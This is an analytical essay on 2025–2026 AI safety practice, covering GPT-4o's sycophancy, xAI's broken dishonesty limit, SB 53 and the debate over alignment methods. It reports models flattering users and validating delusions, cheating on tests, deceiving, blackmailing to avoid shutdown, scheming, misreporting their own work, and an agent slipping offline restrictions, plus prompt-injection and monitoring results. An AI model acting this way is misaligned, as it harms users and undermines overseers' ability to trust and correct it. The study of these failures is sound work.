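Shares this small also limit what a better A/B test could detect. Suppose OpenAI gives a new version to 10,000 people, leaves another 10,000 on the old one, and checks both groups for signs of psychosis or mania. At 0.07%, it should find about seven people in the old group. If the new version doubled the rate, it would find about 14 in the new group, a difference that could easily be chance. With 40,000 people in each group, it would expect 28 and 56, which would be hard to dismiss as chance. A trial can therefore be large enough to show that users like a model but too small to show that the model is dangerous for a few of them.

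### Did the next model flatter less?

The best evidence that OpenAI's repairs worked comes from outsiders' tests of GPT-5, which did not rely on the company's description of its process. In October 2025 Common Sense Media and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the specific condition rather than a general recommendation to call a crisis line. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had earlier worked with OpenAI, also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises.

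Vasan said GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, and the MIT laboratory found that it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Those weaknesses matter because the worst cases involved people who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. It also began to suggest breaks, search for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and alert parents whose children said they planned to hurt themselves.

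The repair then caused a problem for OpenAI, because some of the users who disliked GPT-5's cooler manner felt that they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman had announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. The head of ChatGPT declared his "Code Orange" in the same month. Customers could now choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

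This was partly another promise kept, since OpenAI had said in April that it would give users more control over how ChatGPT behaved. A chatbot can also be friendly without flattering people, for example by telling someone kindly that their business plan is bad. But people who want to hear that they are right can now look for the personality most likely to agree with them. If the friendlier personalities agree with users who are wrong more often than the default one does, OpenAI has weakened its fix. A sycophancy test could measure this by comparing the personalities the way a company compares two versions of a model.

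### What would a sycophancy test have shown?

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, tested ChatGPT after the rollback. He agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had a sycophancy test, but asked what such a test would have shown. His question seriously weakens the view that OpenAI only lacked a test, because a company can measure the wrong kind of sycophancy, or measure the right kind and launch anyway.

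xAI's results illustrate both possibilities. Since Grok 4 it had tested whether users' wrong suggestions changed a model's answers to factual questions. For its spring 2026 model it added a second test, described in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The company took the opening of a real conversation, such as a question about UFO sightings, and made two versions, one from a user who believed in aliens and one from a user who did not. A model counted as sycophantic if it gave the two users substantially different answers.

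On the factual questions, Grok 4.20 changed its answer 4% of the time, compared with 7% for Grok 4. On the paired conversations, the two models scored 35% and 36%. Someone who saw only the factual results would conclude that xAI had nearly halved the problem. The paired-conversation test may be too strict, because a good answer can reasonably address what the user believes, but it is closer to the complaint about HH, which concerned opinions and plans more than facts.

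xAI also ran simulated conversations with users who held persistent delusions. Grok 4.20 validated the delusions in 2% of them, Grok 4 in 4% and Grok 4.1 in 8%. OpenAI could have learned something useful from a test like this in the spring of 2025.

xAI released Grok 4.1 even though its sycophancy rate on the company's own test was roughly three times that of Grok 4. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports a rate of 0.19 when the model reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it did not, compared with 0.07 for Grok 4. xAI wrote that training had made Grok 4.1 less sycophantic, which may be true in comparison with the same model before that training, but it did not publish the earlier figure. xAI had no limit for sycophancy, so its rules did not require a delay at any score.

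### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI did set a limit for dishonesty. In August 2025 it published a risk management framework alongside the late model card for Grok 4, and promised to deploy only models that lied on fewer than half of the questions in the MASK honesty test. The limit was lenient and a doubtful measure of danger, but because it was a number, anyone could compare it with xAI's results.

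The following week xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, which lied on 71.9% of the questions. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had violated its policy soon after adopting it. In the model's card, xAI argued that Grok Code Fast 1 had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. These would be fair arguments for giving coding models a different limit, but the policy contained no such exception, and xAI did not acknowledge making one.

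The release is therefore a clear case of an overridden warning. xAI had a test and a rule, and it knew the model had failed because it published the result itself, but it was unwilling to follow the rule. The harm was probably small, because a model that helps programmers has fewer occasions to lie. But this also means that xAI broke its rule at the first inconvenience, when it could have quickly revised the rule instead.

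xAI exceeded the limit again in September. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), that model lied on 47% of the questions when it reasoned first and on 63% when it answered immediately. The company had found a partial remedy. A short instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user reduced the rates to 21% and 54%. It did not include the instruction in the model's standard system prompt and recommended it to developers who particularly needed truthful answers. Perhaps xAI wanted to leave developers free to write fictional characters, for whom such an instruction would be a nuisance. Even with the instruction, the faster mode would have failed.

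Grok 4.1 narrowly passed the 50% limit, scoring 49% with reasoning and 46% without. With 1,000 questions, chance can move a score near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction. There is roughly a one in four chance that the true rate behind the 49% is above the limit, and a company that took the limit seriously would want a larger margin.

xAI kept the 50% limit in its next framework, dated 30 December 2025. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), it cited OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode as an example of why sycophancy needs testing. It also wrote that its own models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings. Six weeks earlier it had reported that Grok 4.1 lied on almost half of the MASK questions and was more sycophantic than Grok 4. Both statements can be true if the tests exaggerate what happens in ordinary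 use, but xAI did not publish the real-world measurements.

### From a weak rule to a vague one

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from 30 June, drops the limit on dishonesty and contains no other numerical thresholds. In other respects it is stricter. xAI now calls its evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use" and commits to proceeding only if it judges the risks acceptable. It names sycophancy among the behaviours it trains against, and it lists harmful manipulation as a major risk, which it had not done in December.

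There were good reasons to drop the old MASK limit. The test counts a model as lying when it plays a role that its instructions gave it, so a low score may show only that the model refuses to play roles. But the August framework let outsiders establish with simple arithmetic that xAI had broken its rule. xAI now decides what is acceptable and does not publish the standard, so it would be very difficult to show that any release had broken it.

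The missing numbers also make the company's later reports hard to interpret. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published under xAI's current business name, SpaceXAI, says that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds on dangerous biological knowledge, but the framework doesn't give those thresholds. Grok 4.6 answered 67.4% of the questions correctly on the virology test, on which human experts had scored about 22%. There may be a sensible reason why this is still below the threshold, for instance that the threshold concerns complete plans for a weapon rather than individual answers, but readers can't judge that reason unless the company publishes it.

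| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty score | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Late August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47% (63% without reasoning) | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% (46% without reasoning) | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK without obvious role-play |
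| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK without obvious role-play |

The dishonesty scores fell from 49% to below 2% in nine months, but xAI changed the test twice in that time. The current version is a better test of honesty because it no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. But without a score for Grok 4.1 on this version, nobody outside the company can say how much of the fall comes from more honest models and how much from the change in grading. Between the two most recent models, whose scores can be compared, dishonesty nearly tripled from a very low level.

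### Safety reports closer to the launch

xAI's clearest improvement since Grok 4's six-week delay is in when it publishes. Grok 4.5 went on sale on 8 July 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days later. The card for Grok 4.6 has the same date as its launch in the European Union, 12 August, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company updated for the new model. The progress was not steady, since Grok 4.20 was already available in xAI's apps when the company wrote its card.

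xAI launched Grok 4.5 eight days after declaring evaluations a precondition for release. The late model card does not break that rule, which requires xAI to run the tests before release but not to publish the results by then. However, the rule did not help anyone deciding in the first week whether to build on the model.

xAI has also become more open about its mistakes. According to AI Lab Watch, it edited Grok 4's card without announcing the change. A year later, it put a list of changes at the front of the Grok 4.6 card, including corrected results for honesty and self-harm. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI admitted that the near-perfect refusal results it had reported for Grok 4 came from tests that used only English prompts, although it had described them as multilingual. When xAI ran the test in all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of the harmful requests.

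Publishing a bad result has not necessarily changed what xAI does about it. Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, about twice as many as Grok 4. On another test, attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded 33% of the time, compared with at most 5% for Grok 4.1. xAI's comment on the first result was that the model refuses most requests. The company said it would continue to explore additional safeguards, and released the model in the meantime. It gave outside evaluators an early version to test. It also published far more about Grok 4.20's behaviour than it had about Grok 4's, so customers could at least see the risk.

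The purpose of the cards has shifted as well. In April 2026 xAI introduced the Grok 4.20 card as an assessment of the model's safety. By July SpaceXAI said the "primary purpose" of the Grok 4.5 card was to detail the model's capabilities, to show where it is most useful. The card still includes safety results, after the comparisons with rival products. If a safety report also helps to sell the model, the company has a commercial reason to publish it on time, which may be why the delay shrank. It also has a reason to prefer tests that flatter the product.

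### What the law adds

A company can abandon a voluntary limit whenever it likes, so it matters whether anyone else can hold it to its rules. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes this partly possible. Among other things, it requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety and security policies, as Drew explained. Under SB 53, a release like that of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 in August, which broke a promise, could also break the law.

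But a law that makes companies keep their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. xAI may have removed the 50% limit for this reason, but the timing makes that uncertain. The company still included the limit in December 2025, in a framework that it said complied with SB 53. Six months later, it rewrote the document using the terms of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and it may have dropped the limit as part of that change or because MASK was a poor test.

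SB 53's central concept would not have covered the GPT-4o update. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
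- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Flattery is not one of these. The crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted also affected separate people in separate conversations, so even a much larger number would not add up to a single incident. OpenAI's promise to block launches over a model's behaviour might not help either, because it was made in a blog post, and the company's formal safety framework of April 2025 did not cover sycophancy. OpenAI could therefore break the promise most relevant to HH while following the policy that the law protects.

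The European rules come somewhat closer, to judge by the framework that xAI based on the EU code. That framework covers harm to public health and the risk that people will misuse a highly manipulative model on a large scale. Under it, xAI may run new evaluations when it releases an updated model, whereas OpenAI's framework covered incremental updates only if capabilities rose unexpectedly. HH would still have been hard to fit into xAI's framework, because its users were asking ordinary questions and receiving too much praise, which is not misuse.

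An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks but does not require developers to show the US government certain advanced models up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the law firm Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). Thirty days would be twice as long as METR had with o3. But a company rushing to launch can decline, even though its model is the kind that most needs the extra time.

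Authorities and families have also relied on laws that were not written for AI launches. In January 2026 California's attorney general, citing criminal and civil law, ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of sexual images of real people without their consent and of child sexual abuse material (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Such cases begin only after someone has been hurt, and they take years, but they do not depend on a catastrophe or on what a company chose to promise. For a fault like HH's, they may put more pressure on a company than the rules about release.

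## Did the alignment methods fail, or the decisions about using them?

Laws and lawsuits can push companies to use their safety methods more carefully, but how much that helps depends on whether the methods work when used carefully. Some researchers think that prosaic alignment, which relies on today's training and testing, worked reasonably well against flattery once OpenAI made the effort. Others think flattery was an easy problem, and that OpenAI's trouble with it is a bad sign for harder ones.

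### Where the faults lay

A harmful model can reach the public because of a fault in training, measurement or the decision to release. Training is at fault if it gives the model a behaviour nobody intended, and measurement is at fault if the tests do not reveal that behaviour. The decision is at fault if the company launches despite evidence of a problem, or before it has the evidence its own rules require.

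| Case in 2025 | Training | Measurement | Decision to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (HH) | Too much weight on users' approval | No sycophancy test; the A/B test favoured flattery | Launched over testers' doubts |
| GG, which replaced HH | Also sycophantic | Fault known by May | Kept as the default until August |
| o3 | Sometimes cheated on tasks | No biological tests after specialist fine-tuning | No known warning overridden |
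| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No known fault | Outsiders could not judge the tests | No known warning overridden |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | None known; instructions caused the posts | Tests missed the problem, unless xAI skipped them | At fault if xAI skipped them |
| Grok 4 | Searched for Musk's views; refused too little | Tests probably too narrow | Unclear, because xAI gave no test dates |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Lied on 71.9% of a test's questions | None known; xAI measured the lying | Launched above xAI's own limit |
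| Early Opus 4 checkpoint | Schemed often; Anthropic had left out some data | Apollo and Anthropic noticed | Trained further before launch |

A late or missing report, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, does not by itself show a fault in any of these places.

HH is the only case with clear faults in all three. Its measurement fault was also broader than one missing test. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. It also found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they generally did. A test that asks each question in a fresh conversation would miss this effect.

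It matters which fault a company repairs. Suppose that training produces a certain fault with probability *t*, that the tests miss it with probability *m*, and that the company launches with probability *d* even when the tests find it. The fault then reaches the public with probability

*t* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *d*]

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a fault, and the company ignores half of the warnings from its tests. If the tests miss the fault 30% of the time, there is a 13% chance that it reaches the public. Heeding every warning would reduce this to 6%. If the tests miss the fault 95% of the time, heeding every warning would only reduce the chance from 19.5% to 19%. Better management therefore helps much more with faults that tests usually catch, such as flattery, than with faults they usually miss.

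### The case for the methods

Sycophancy was a known problem long before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. Anthropic began testing Claude for it in 2022, before its first public release. HH's testers noticed something was wrong even without such a test.

OpenAI then reduced sycophancy through retraining. It trained GPT-5 on examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much, and taught it not to. OpenAI reported that on prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. Its announcement is quoted in *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an If Anyone Builds It essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of current methods. In the defenders' view, OpenAI had workable tools for training and measurement but used them too late.

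Researchers at the laboratories have made the same argument about more worrying behaviour. In early 2025, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, was nervous enough to write an internal memo, because models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and deceiving people, and most of them would blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he wrote that the memo "didn't age well". Anthropic had created some training data targeting this kind of behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

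Leike also relies on automated audits. One AI tries to make the model misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as a shutdown it could prevent by harming people, and another AI judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's best. However, Leike wrongly attributes the "MechaHitler" posts, one of his examples of the earlier trouble, to Grok 4. They came from Grok 3 after a change to its instructions, so they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

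Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who had criticised the launch of Grok 4, is also fairly optimistic. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he wrote that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. He thinks perhaps the best news is that they have shown little scheming or collusion, so companies can use models to monitor other models. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate his intuitions, not measurements.

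Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that alignment is easier than expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects progress to stay smooth enough that no single new model gives its owner a decisive advantage. OpenAI did recover from HH and learn from it, but an industry or a species can be "OK" while individual users are seriously harmed.

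### Do the defenders rely on repair after release?

In HH's case, the decisions failed, since OpenAI overrode its testers and did not release the retrained model until August. The early Opus 4 checkpoint is better evidence for defenders of the alignment methods, because Anthropic reduced most of the deception before it released the model.

Anthropic's early testing did not rid Claude of sycophancy either. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against its advice. An automated grader made these judgements and may have misclassified some conversations, but the results suggest the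 problem was still common in some areas four years after Anthropic began testing for it.

Anthropic then trained its next models on practice scenarios based on the ways people had pushed back. It tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not claim the new data caused the improvement, because much else had changed between the two models.

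Anthropic also faced the conflict between honesty and popularity that OpenAI had handled badly. In December 2025 it reported that its newest models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations. But when the models had to continue older real conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus.

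The 10% is hard to interpret because Anthropic had not selected conversations that had actually gone wrong. Still, a company with good tests and no scandal had made its best model push back less, partly because of how users felt about it. The methods evidently can reduce flattery, but someone still has to decide how much flattery to accept, which can't be settled by testing.

The audits also have a weakness, because Anthropic uses one Claude model to play the user and another to grade the conversation. A reader who replied to Leike's post argued that closely related models doing automated research may make the same subtle errors of judgement, with nobody independent to catch them. The same worry applies to audits. Anthropic spot-checks the grades by hand, which helps catch errors that people can recognise.

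### A plan that people do not follow

Mowshowitz concluded from HH that OpenAI needed more than a sycophancy test. He complained that the company tests for particular problems and not for worrying behaviour in general. He wanted its staff to brainstorm what else might go wrong and write a test for everything in the Model Spec, though he did not expect even that to be enough for a superintelligent AI.

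Critics like him consider the people who carry out a safety plan to be part of it. HH had a well-known fault that OpenAI could have tested for, and the company released it in an ordinary month with no rival launch to match. If the plan fails under so little pressure, it is little comfort that the techniques would have worked. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation.

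This is a good argument against relying on companies' goodwill, but a weaker one against the techniques. Medical researchers distinguish between how well a drug works in patients who take it and how much good it does once doctors prescribe it, since many patients stop taking it. Similarly, HH is evidence that prosaic methods do less good in practice than they could, but not that they fail when a company uses them.

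John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks commercial pressure also affects which methods companies believe in. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024, he imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to powerful AI and consults two safety thinkers. One thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other's view can be loosely interpreted as allowing it, so Sam adopts the second view. The bias is plausible, but the story is not evidence that any company chose its methods this way.

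Wentworth says the same bias affects research. In his example, Alice works on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves on. Bob picks an easier problem and produces results, so he keeps his funding whether or not his problem matters. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob. Wentworth admits that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. One later reviewer of the post agreed that laboratories have an incentive to think alignment is easy, but thought much of what Wentworth criticises was a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. Sycophancy is relatively easy to measure, so it may well attract more research than it deserves. But HH got through because OpenAI had not measured it.

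### What flattery can teach about hidden faults

The critics' most important argument is that success with visible, reversible faults is little evidence of success with faults that trial and error can't fix. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argues that humanity will probably survive if this approach works for AI, because people can fix the problems they see. The danger therefore lies mostly in situations where it doesn't work. HH's flattery was a visible, reversible fault, since users noticed it within days and OpenAI could restore the previous model in about a day.

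Trial and error can fail because a model behaves well to deceive its testers, or because its abilities grow so suddenly that the first attempt has to succeed. It can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol, for example, made engines run more smoothly, and only a large test lasting decades would have revealed how it was harming people.

Wentworth thinks that training on human feedback makes faults harder to see. He compares it to paying programmers for fewer error messages on their manager's dashboard. They will fix some bugs but also write software that fails silently. HH is a poor example of this, because training on users' approval made its flattery so obvious that people joked about it. GG is a better one, because its milder flattery had lasted about a month before HH without forcing OpenAI to withdraw it.

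Even flattery was not fully reversible, since a rollback cannot help users who have already come to harm.

Wentworth's argument also has a gap. When trial and error works, it improves particular techniques, some of which may also help with less visible faults. For example, what Anthropic learned about using training data to discourage blackmail might help with a subtler kind of disobedience. How much it would help is an empirical question, and the critics cannot settle it just by pointing out that flattery was easy to see.

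Yudkowsky and Soares think that flattery is a symptom of a deeper problem. ChatGPT can explain why nobody should encourage a person's delusions, they write, and then encourage them in a long conversation. They describe Allan Brooks, who escaped a delusion partly by asking another company's chatbot about it. That chatbot had not taken part in the earlier conversation, and it quickly recognised the claims as baseless. But New York Times journalists found that it could slide into the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training gives a model only brittle stand-ins for the goals its developers intended, and that further training mostly hides the symptoms.

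They expected companies to reduce the problem and then keep facing new ones. GPT-5's lower sycophancy score is consistent with that prediction, but because their theory fits both the failure and the repair, either one is only weak evidence for it.

They also treat a management choice as evidence about a technical question. In August 2025 they cited months of continued flattery as proof that companies were trying to stop it and could not. But for most of that time, ChatGPT's default model was GG, which OpenAI had kept for its other strengths. OpenAI was working on a fix, so the delay is some evidence of how hard the problem was, but it also reflects what the company was willing to give up.

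If training only hides symptoms, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, then training a model on relationship questions should not make it much more honest about money or health. After Anthropic trained its models on relationship scenarios, it found less sycophancy in personal guidance generally. Anthropic cannot tell how much the new data contributed, so this is only modest evidence against their theory.

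### What would settle the dispute?

The optimists at the laboratories concede that models could have faults that are hard to detect. Leike writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. Barak warns that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because models already have a good sense of their situation.

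Leike and Barak differ on what to do about this. Leike hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and whose work people can still check, then have it help with the harder problem. Barak does not think current models are aligned well enough to take over the research. He expects it to need many rounds of experiments, and he points out that companies will meanwhile be using AI where more is at stake.

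The defenders' case would be much stronger if routine tests caught a serious hidden fault before release, especially if the testers had no earlier incident to guide them. The closest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. It misreported its own work, and a customer might not have noticed. But OpenAI's testers had a hint of what to look for, because the company's agents had broken out of a hacking test that summer. Nothing published suggests that the model was hiding a long-term aim.

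OpenAI also did not yet know why the model had become worse and planned to investigate, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain of OpenAI said it was difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits. The measurement and the decision had worked, but OpenAI had not solved the training problem.

An incident with another OpenAI model on 20 September shows why catching a fault may not be enough. During training, an agent that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That response was fast enough for a conversation with a chatbot, but it would have been too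 slow to stop an agent that could do irreversible damage within an hour.

The critics' case would be stronger if a model passed its tests because it recognised them, then behaved differently in use. Leike reports some evidence against this for Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed a set of training data that was making the model suspect it was being tested, and the final model was less suspicious and behaved better. If it had been behaving well only because it noticed the tests, its behaviour should have got worse. Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

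A long period without known hidden faults would not settle much, because the tests might have missed some. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the faults themselves. They already build "model organisms", real models that they deliberately make misbehave in artificial settings to study the behaviour. A company could secretly plant a fault in such a model and give it to its usual testers for the usual number of days. If the testers reliably found faults of this kind without being told what to look for, the defenders could claim that the methods work on more than flattery. If the testers needed that hint, the critics would be right to take little comfort from how OpenAI repaired HH.
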